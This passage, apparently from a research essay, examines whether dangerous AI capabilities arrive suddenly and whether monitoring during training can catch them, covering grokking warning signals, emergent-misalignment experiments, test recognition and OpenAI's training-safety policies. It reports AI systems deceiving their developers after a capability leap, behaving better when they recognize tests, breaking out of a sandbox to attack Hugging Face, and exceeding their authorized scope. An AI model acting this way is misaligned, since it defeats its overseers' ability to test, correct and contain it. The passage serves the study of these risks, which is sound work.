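Other measures barely changed. In the last week of November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still ranked seventh on Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). It trailed the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, by 24 points, which means users would prefer the newer model's answer about 53% of the time. Many everyday requests don't need the ability that ARC-AGI-3 tests, so models could gain that ability with little effect on their Arena scores.

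### Evidence from inside a large training run

To find out whether an ability arrives suddenly in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), researchers would need to give the same test to frequent checkpoints from a single training run. They would have to keep the software and reasoning budget fixed, and the test would need a continuous score and enough questions to keep noise low.

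Published checkpoints from large models are usually too far apart to show the shape of a jump. Du and colleagues saved one about every 43 billion tokens. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model, gives results for 54 checkpoints between 40 billion and 4.19 trillion tokens, or about one every 78 billion. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens, so neither series would have a checkpoint during that change. Seeing the shape of a jump that lasts 1% of a run takes perhaps ten checkpoints within it, or 1,000 across the whole run if nobody knows in advance when it will happen.

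Noise is the other difficulty. Most of the tests in *ZGCM-1* had between 50 and 200 questions. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, a score typically varies by about five points by chance, and the difference between two checkpoints by about seven, so a ten-point rise could easily be luck. *ZGCM-1* warns about this and averages groups of five checkpoints, but some of those averages span about 500 billion tokens, which would blur any sudden change.

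*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) measures how well checkpoints of a model with 30 billion weights carry out whole tasks, and uses records of their actions to see which behaviours improve. Such tests come closer than question-answering to the abilities that worry people. But the checkpoints cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For post-training, the later stage that often includes reinforcement learning, the paper compares models only before and after it. Epoch AI notes that progress sped up at about the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, so checkpoints from within post-training may matter more.

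Testing only the finished model can also miss abilities that appeared and then weakened during training. The smallest Pythia model in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* partly lost its induction heads late in training. Their score for finding the right earlier token fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

Frontier companies normally publish results only for finished models, and the checkpoint series described here come from much smaller ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra learned to handle unfamiliar games within a few days of training or improved steadily over months.

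## Whether a capability can be detected before it shows in behaviour

Induction heads and the modular-addition circuit grew inside their networks while the answers hardly changed, so a developer who has every checkpoint of a large training run might be able to detect an ability in the network's internals before it shows in behaviour. Researchers have proposed several internal signals for this, mostly for grokking, where the delay before the network generalises is long enough to allow a warning. A good signal must change early in networks that will acquire the ability and stay unchanged in networks that never do, but few studies have checked for false alarms.

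### How a network groups its answers

A network learning multiplication modulo 97 has 97 possible answers. Just before its last layer, it turns each question into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how well these points group by answer. It divides the average squared distance between the centres of the groups by the average squared distance of points from their own centre. If these averages are 4 and 2, the ratio is 2, and if the groups then tighten until the second average is 0.5, the ratio rises to 8. It raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

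In eight runs, the networks passed 95% accuracy on unseen questions between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps earlier. In a single run on the table of reorderings of five objects, it came almost 15,000 steps early. But the alarm gave no advance warning in runs with more training data. With 40% of the multiplication table to train on, it came 500 steps after the ability appeared, and with 50% it came at the same time.

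All the networks that Golwala used to time the alarm eventually generalized, so the experiments can't show how often it would be false. The alarm also gives little idea of when the ability will arrive. In five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%. The measure sorts unseen questions by their correct answers, so it works only for an ability that someone can already test.

Golwala also used the alarm to trigger a cut in weight decay to a tenth, and three networks then generalized at about step 16,300 on average, instead of 5,600. So a warning can give someone the chance to delay an ability. But this doesn't show that the alarm had identified a special moment, because weaker weight decay lengthens the delay in grokking anyway.

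Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, used properties that the correct rule must have. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a network that has learned to add should respond to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 alike. They measured the mismatch with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If a network choosing between two answers gives one of them 90% in one order and 10% in the other, the mismatch is 1.76. With 90% and 80%, it is 0.04.

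Across 20 runs of each task, networks whose mismatch fell below a certain level reached perfect accuracy on unseen questions and the others did not, although the boundary was slightly blurred. The tasks included modular arithmetic, distances on a graph, and comparisons such as who is older. Checking whether two orders agree doesn't require the right answers, which is an advantage over Golwala's ratio. However, the ability appeared while the mismatch was falling, so the measure tracks the change more than it predicts it. Using the measure also requires knowing the rule's symmetries in advance, and nobody knows which symmetries a general core would have.

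### Curvature in the loss

Other signals come from the shape of the loss around the current weights. Suppose we update a network on one batch of data, A, and then on another, B. We then return to the starting weights and update on B first, then A. If the loss slopes evenly, the order makes no difference, but if it curves, the two orders can lead to different weights.

For example, suppose a single weight w is at 1 and the step size is 0.1. Batch A has the loss w², whose slope is 2w, and batch B has the loss w, whose slope is 1. Training on A then B takes the weight to 0.8 and then 0.7, while training on B then A takes it to 0.9 and then 0.72. The commutator defect is the gap between the two end points, 0.02, divided by the product of the steps that A and B would each take from the start, 0.2 × 0.1, so here it equals 1.

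Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured this defect in small transformers. One task was to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and the other was to track how deeply brackets nest. Xu counted a warning when the defect passed both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum. In Xu's run-by-run tables, the warning came before generalization in 26 of the 27 runs that generalized, and never came in the other one. At the slowest learning rates, it came within the first 5% of the time to generalization.

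Those long warnings are less useful than they seem. In three bracket runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and the networks generalized at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively, so the runs with earlier alarms generalized later. Xu reports that the warning time on the command task grows as a power of the time to generalization, with an exponent of 1.18. But an alarm that always came at step 1,000 would produce almost the same law. It would give 700 steps of warning in a run that generalized at step 1,700 and 114,000 steps in one that generalized at step 115,000, and a power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.21.

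The evidence on false alarms is weaker still. Xu reports no false positives among six control networks trained without weight decay, but only in the sense that none of them generalized. The alarm may still have gone off. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a companion study of modular arithmetic, found that the defect grew to 30 to 50 times its early value in controls that never generalized. In those controls, only the fixed minimum could have kept Xu's alarm from going off.

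The defect seems to play a causal role, since generalization came later or not at all when Xu suppressed the weight movements associated with it. But the networks had at most about 1.5 million weights, and Xu has not tested the signal on models with billions.

The ordinary learning curve can also help predict grokking. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that certain slow oscillations in the first few epochs predict that a network will grok if trained for much longer. Their method is meant to spare researchers long training runs, so it forecasts whether grokking will happen, not when.

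### Measures built after the fact

A more basic weakness of most progress measures is that researchers define them by studying a finished circuit, which doesn't exist yet in the middle of a training run. They then apply the measures to old checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nearly all evidence of early warning is retrospective in this way, including the evidence for the local learning coefficient.

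Even on simple tasks, the method relies on prior knowledge. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies Nanda and colleagues' measures to a rule that forms a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid. The researchers could separate the part of the network's output that followed the rule from the rest because they already knew the pattern. They also selected four runs that had clearly grokked, so the sample could not contain a false alarm.

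Choosing a measure after the jump can also make a coincidence look like a prediction. If researchers try 100 useless quantities, and each has a 5% chance of moving shortly before a jump, about five will seem to predict it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* describes a measure that needed no labelled answers and appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning of grokking. The measure then failed a test whose terms the study had fixed in advance. It raised alarms in networks that never generalized, and it had largely been detecting changes the experimenter made to training.

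Some researchers are trying to do without a finished circuit. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers measures that require no analysis of the task and reports that they reveal hidden progress on sparse parity, modular addition and related problems. It acknowledges that this generality makes the measures harder to interpret. A developer might learn that something was changing inside a model without learning what, which may not help much with a large model, where something is always changing.

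Another approach is to learn the order in which skills usually appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studied models with 410 million to 13 billion weights and found that skills appeared in much the same order, even in model families trained on different data. It also compared function vectors, which summarize a model's internal activity during a task. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves, so the researchers could predict the curve for a combined skill without testing it. A developer could use these patterns to check whether a model was acquiring skills earlier than expected. But the method works best for skills that earlier models have already acquired, and the first model to develop a general core would have no predecessors to compare with.

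### A forecast made in advance

The most careful test so far comes from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, which tried to predict when induction heads would form in 30 two-layer transformers. The networks were trained on an artificial language with identical settings except for the random seed, and they learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning signal was the previous-token head reaching a certain strength, which typically happened 975 steps before a network learned to copy. Networks that reached this threshold sooner almost always learned to copy sooner. A threshold on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened.

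The author then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to new networks, predicting a 300-step interval in which each would gain the ability. The ability arrived within that interval in all ten wider networks and in nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. The fixed interval failed when the learning rate was halved, because the gap between the alarm and the ability became about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appeared, and a revised rule based on that fraction was right in all five further test runs. Under that rule, an alarm at step 5,000 would predict the ability between steps 5,550 and 6,800.

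To measure false alarms, the author trained networks that could not learn to copy, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. The author then designed a language in which the previous token helps with ordinary predictions, so that a previous-token head is useful even without copying. In that language, the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. Requiring a slight improvement in copying as well as a strong previous-token head removed the false alarms and still gave about 1,900 steps of warning.

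This failure matters for a general core because the presence of the core's parts will be weak evidence that it is about to form if training builds most of them for other purposes, as the leap law suggests. The repaired alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

The study also looked at public language models with up to about a billion weights. In three families, the previous-token head formed before the ability to copy. In OLMo-2, one of the three, the head was present after 1 billion tokens, while copying first appeared at the 21-billion-token checkpoint. The forecasts can't be tested on these models, because their developers published only one run for each setup. Frontier developers have the same problem. Also, for most of the abilities that worry people, nobody knows which part forms first.

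### What a smooth score implies

The probability a model gives to the right answer can rise smoothly with model size even when accuracy jumps. In 2022 a group of researchers proposed using such curves to foresee a sharp left turn without looking inside the model. If larger models gave steadily more probability to deceptive or power-seeking answers, developers would have reason to expect that behaviour later.

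Paul Christiano defended the basic idea in the discussion that followed. He took the smooth curves as good evidence that the model was changing smoothly and that the jump came from how the test scored answers. Anyone who knew how long the answers were, how much the model's scores varied and what counted as success could then estimate where accuracy would rise. He suggested showing a forecaster only the smaller models' results and asking them to predict the large models' results, and he expected the forecaster to succeed.

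Gwern Branwen thought this inference was a leap. When one measure of a model changes smoothly and another jumps, the smooth one doesn't necessarily reflect what is happening inside the model. Induction heads, for example, form abruptly but leave only a small bump in the loss. Nor had anyone shown that the curves looked different on tests where models never improved, and if every curve is smooth, smoothness can't identify which tests performance is about to jump on.

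Christiano answered that accuracy and loss improve together when induction heads form, and that even parity involves a smooth internal change during its plateau. But he agreed that such a change may not show in the loss, that people might not know where to look for it, and that it might not exist in every case. His position is therefore close to Branwen's on whether people could detect a capability early in practice. The later forecasts of copying fit both views. A gradual internal change did give early warning, but the small early improvement in copying had almost no relation to when the jump came.

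The proposers clarified that they expected to predict whether a jump would come, not when. Even that is uncertain, since the probability of a harmful answer may rise only because the model is getting better at producing sensible text. Wei and colleagues found that right and wrong answers could gain probability together. A flat curve doesn't rule out the capability either. Branwen cited a test on which Google's PaLM scored at chance at every size, but when researchers prompted it to reason step by step, the largest version got nearly everything right.

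Christiano's suggested experiment now has a partial counterpart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that trains small models further on a target task and measures how much extra data they need to acquire it. The trend in these measurements predicted whether the ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation. But the method requires a task that researchers can already specify, and it again predicts whether an ability will be present at a given scale, not when it will appear during a run.

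### Stopping when the core appears

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis suggests building tools that recognize the general core and running them continuously during training. Developers would stop the run as soon as the tools detected the core. They would then have a weak general intelligence that couldn't yet overpower anyone, and they could use it to study alignment.

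Ruthenis doubts that detecting the core in time would be easy. The inspection tools would have to be much better than those available when he was writing. The core might also grow so fast that developers would have to pause and inspect the model very often, which would add cost and delay. And the system they stopped might already be close to causing a catastrophe, since even a digital copy of a human genius could be dangerous. He still thinks the plan could be part of a workable approach.

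Calibration may be an even harder problem. The forecasts of copying relied on dozens of networks in which copying had already emerged. Researchers could calibrate on small models if a general core can form in them, but if it forms only in the largest runs, they would have to recognize it the first time without an earlier example.

False alarms would also be a problem, because each one would stop a run. Suppose a core forms in 5 of every 100 runs, and the detector catches 90% of them but raises a false alarm in 20% of the other runs. It would then raise 4.5 true alarms and 19 false ones on average, so about four alarms in five would be false. Developers in a race might soon start ignoring them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that nobody has published a system that monitors a run, intervenes and rechecks the model at scale.

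### How long a warning has to be

A warning is useful only if people can act on it before the dangerous behaviour becomes possible. In the worst case, the signal becomes detectable just after a check, so nobody sees it until the next one. The time between the signal becoming detectable and the behaviour becoming possible must therefore be longer than the interval between checks plus the time needed to interpret the result and act.

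Suppose developers check for a capability every 3 days and need 5 days to interpret the result and act on it. If the capability is detectable 10 days before it shows in behaviour, they have enough time, because they need at most 8 days. If it is detectable only 1 day before, they can't act in time however often they check, since interpreting and acting take 5 days. With 6 days, they succeed only if a check falls within the first day, which happens a third of the time.

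The calculation is different if training stops before people interpret the signal, because the model can't develop further while they study it. The table assumes that stopping takes half a day and the signal is equally likely to appear at any point between checks.

| Window | Check every 3 days, 5 days to interpret and act | Check continuously, 5 days to interpret and act | Check every 3 days, stop first |
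|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Always in time | Always in time | Always in time |
| 6 days | In time 33% of the time | Always in time | Always in time |
| 1 day | Never in time | Never in time | In time 17% of the time |

Stopping the run before investigating helps a great deal, but only if developers are willing to stop for a signal they don't yet understand. With a 1-day window, they would also need to check at least twice a day to be sure of acting in time.

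The window also depends on when in the run the ability arrives. If the 84% rule for copying held for a much larger model, an ability that arrived on day 80 of training would trigger the alarm on about day 67, leaving more than 12 days of warning. One that arrived on day 20 would leave about 3 days. Developers who need 8 days would have enough warning only for abilities that arrive after about day 51. No one has shown that the rule holds for any ability other than copying. If a core went from weak to dangerous as quickly as Ruthenis fears, developers would have to detect its parts before they came together.

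## What sudden or gradual arrival means for catching misalignment

Even when developers know an ability is coming, they still have to find out whether the system will use it as intended. Tests on weaker versions help only if their results still hold once the ability arrives. This depends on whether the ability appears suddenly in both the system's internal workings and its behaviour, develops internally before it shows in behaviour, or improves gradually in both.

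### A sudden change inside and out

Soares illustrates this case with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its staff train an AI in video games and simulations, where it pursues goals that they state in plain English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, which the staff take as a sign that it will accept being shut down. It also answers moral questions well, so they conclude that alignment was easy. Then its abilities leap far beyond its training. On Soares's account, what it learned about thinking accurately carries over to new situations, but its willingness to be shut down does not, and it begins to deceive the staff when that is useful.

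Soares expects this because his "attractor well" pulls systems towards good reasoning but not towards our goals. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes restates the argument in terms of new options. Natural selection gave our ancestors a desire for sex, which led to children until people invented contraception. An AI that invents things would also create options for itself that its developers never tested.

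Suppose a developer thinks a system that accepts shutdown is equally likely to have the right goals or to have the wrong goals and not yet have found a way to resist. If a system with the wrong goals would resist in 1% of tests, 100 tests without resistance raise the odds of the right goals to nearly 3 to 1, and 500 raise them to about 150 to 1. If it would never resist until its abilities leapt, no number of such tests before the leap changes the odds.

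Soares's claim that earlier success counts for little therefore holds only if wrong goals have almost no visible effect before the leap. But a system that is still bad at deception might try it and fail, giving developers early evidence. Yudkowsky's imagined AI that waits until it can hide everything must already plan well enough to know that it should wait.

Soares also says he wouldn't be reassured by a model that answers moral questions as well as other questions, because it could know the answers without caring about them. He admits that most of the early warning he expects has already appeared, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't say in advance which levels, so his view is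 hard to test before it matters.

If he is right, test scores would look good up to the last checkpoint before the change, and the first informative test would be on the new system. Developers would have to rely on containing that system and stopping the run quickly. Byrnes, who is mostly pessimistic, thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. If people check an AI's work at every step, it has fewer chances to reach untested options.

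### A core that is still weak

If the core grows inside the system before it affects behaviour, developers have some time to study it. Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that they would probably study the system's older machinery instead.

Suppose the core makes 1% of a system's decisions, older machinery makes the other 99%, and both make mistakes equally often. A method that corrects only the older machinery would remove 99% of the mistakes, so developers who compared it with a method that corrects only the core would keep the first. Once the core makes 90% of the decisions, the method they kept removes only 10% of the mistakes.

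Ruthenis expects several common methods to fail in this way. A tool that looks for a known "deception" module would miss a system that could build a new module that does the same job. Blocking a harmful ability would fail for the same reason, and removing the system's ability to build new modules would also remove its generality. Training a system to reject harmful plans by reflex might not last either, since people sometimes get rid of their own reflexes by reflecting on them, as in therapy for a phobia.

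His argument assumes that the core is separate from the older machinery. If the core reuses older parts, as the hardest function in Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms did, some lessons about those parts should also apply to the core. And if AI systems crossed the threshold long ago, as a commenter on his essay suggested, today's models are already the right kind of system to experiment on.

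Researchers would have to recognize the core before they could aim experiments at it, and Ruthenis doubts that behavioural tests would be enough to identify it. A language model that plays a newly invented game well might be combining what it learned about similar games. Any system that could pass a more demanding test, such as inventing a new field of science, might already be dangerous.

### Alignment that changes abruptly during training

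Researchers can already watch alignment change in small experiments. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on the narrow task of writing code with hidden security flaws. Afterward, its answers on topics unrelated to code included statements that it was willing to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in a simpler setting and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They froze the original model and trained only a small add-on that could push its internal state in a single direction. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-weight model trained on risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, but the change in its answers didn't coincide with a sharp turn in the add-on's direction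 at about step 200. When they then trained the model on safe advice and again on risky advice, the direction kept swinging back and forth.

The scoring can also make the change look more abrupt than it is, as with the benchmarks that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. Following Turner and colleagues, Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if another model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50.

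Rao and colleagues also found that a repair can look more durable than it is. Training the model on just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to repair it, and it stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the repaired model became misaligned again.

The largest study of when the change happens is *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Schreiber and Goldstein had GPT-4o and 12 open models complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

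Seven of the open-model runs became misaligned, and Schreiber and Goldstein checked about eight checkpoints from each. On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before they could detect any misalignment. In one DeepSeek run, alignment barely changed until step 8 of 40 and then got sharply worse. So the models learned the skill before they became misaligned, whereas Soares expects both to happen at once. The experiment only partly tests his claim, because the misalignment came from bad training data rather than a leap in ability.

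Stopping training early may therefore avoid misalignment, but the right moment is hard to find. The model Qwen3-235B showed no detectable misalignment up to step 24 with one random seed, but only up to step 12 with another. A developer who used the first run to choose when to stop would have stopped the second run 12 steps too late. The early-stopped Qwen model also did about as badly as the fully trained one when Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

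Results from smaller models were a poor guide to misalignment in larger ones. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Models that started out better aligned also tended to worsen more, although Schreiber and Goldstein note that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. This modestly supports Soares's view that good early scores mean little.

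Other results are more encouraging. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict its alignment scores afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Fierro and Roger that detected emergent misalignment during training by comparing changes in the weights with a known "misalignment" direction, though only in models with about 7 billion weights. Finding that direction requires an example of misalignment, and nobody has one for a general core.

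Misalignment can also return after a fix. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that prevents emergent misalignment by blocking some of a model's internal features. The method worked for one pass through the training data, but the paper reports that the misalignment returned when training continued. Passing a test at one checkpoint may therefore be weak evidence about how the model will behave at a later one.

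### Gradual change and the level at which alignment fails

If abilities and behaviour both improve gradually, weaker systems should show milder versions of later problems, which developers can learn from. But a system's capability when its alignment fails also matters, as the AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn argued in 2022 about the sharp left turn.

Jermyn argued that if systems become misaligned while they are still weak, researchers get many attempts at alignment, because the first badly misaligned systems can't do much damage. If systems become misaligned only after they are much better than people at research, they can help solve the problem while they are still aligned. He thought the most dangerous time for systems to become misaligned was near human level, because they could do serious harm but would be too weak to help much with alignment.

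He added that a model may become able to do harm before it can do original research. A model that could plan well and use published information might make a known pathogen without discovering anything new. Gradual progress is therefore more reassuring if alignment fails before the system becomes dangerous than if it fails afterwards.

In the discussion of Jermyn's argument, a commenter suggested that developers could study human-level systems safely in simulations. Jermyn doubted this because models learn from enormous amounts of human text and might persuade someone in the lab to let them out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely only on running models in isolated environments (sandboxing).

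Even when alignment fails early, AI can advance too quickly for people to fix the problem in time. In Christiano's example, the speed of AI research doubles at ever-shorter intervals. A four-month safety project started at the outset would finish before the first doubling, but one started in month nine would finish a month after the whole series had ended. Real progress would reach some limit before the series was complete, but the time for fixing each problem would still shrink.

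Slow changes are also easy to miss, and noisy test scores are only one reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, warns that the training score can lag behind a model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps, so developers who watch only that score may react late. Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. If a model does something dangerous in one out of 1,000 tasks, there is a 61% chance that it will not appear in 500 tests.

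### Models that recognize tests

A gradual trend can even be misleading if a model learns to recognize tests. Suppose it misbehaves 10% of the time, both in real use and in tests it doesn't recognize, but never in tests it recognizes. If it recognizes 2% of tests, it will misbehave in 9.8% of all tests. If it recognizes 90%, it will misbehave in only 1%. As it learned to recognize more tests, the model would seem to become steadily safer, although its behaviour in real use had not changed.

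In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that a measure of how often a model recognized tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. In the example above, a rise of that size would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour from 9.8% to 7.9%. The 2% and 20.6% figures alone don't show whether the rise was sudden or gradual.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines successive training stages of Olmo3, an open model family. A second AI judged whether each answer to an honesty test showed any sign that the model suspected it was being tested. The table gives the share of answers that did.

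| Training stage | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After training on example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training to reason at length | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous, but a model may distinguish more internally than its writing shows. In six models, Heidari and colleagues found an internal direction that separated test prompts from ordinary user requests with an AUROC above 0.7. This means that a randomly chosen test prompt would score higher along that direction than a randomly chosen ordinary request more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The direction was already present after pre-training and became clearer after training on example answers.

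The direction hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, so it may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and real requests. However, when Heidari and colleagues pushed the models' internal states towards the "test" side, the models mentioned tests more often, which is reasonable evidence of a real link. An outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

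### What developers check during training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposes checks at several points in training and calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It hopes these documents will eventually become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but it admits that such arguments are harder to make about AI systems.

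The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognize tests, set limits that block further progress, and use checkpoints from the run to look for weaknesses in the sandbox. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, that any of them could veto the run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. This stop-first policy helps most when warnings are short. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to a core that formed during pre-training.

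OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. That month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This shows that tests can stop a release, although the model already existed by then. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to the public. It says it also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that frontier models should train without live internet access.

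Outsiders are also gaining some access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that let evaluators see checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire will examine models' internals during training runs, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will check, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them the same access as employees, which these agreements do not give.

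On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers across the industry agree on capability thresholds and prove their safeguards are good enough before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI chose this focus because it has found more capable models harder to monitor.

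The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

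Perplexity would also be a poor way to detect a core that matters for only a few tokens. The skill in the earlier example helps with one token in 10,000, so learning it would lower perplexity by only about 0.04%. A model could gain such a core without getting noticeably closer to the next threshold. Catching it would then depend on the other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity.
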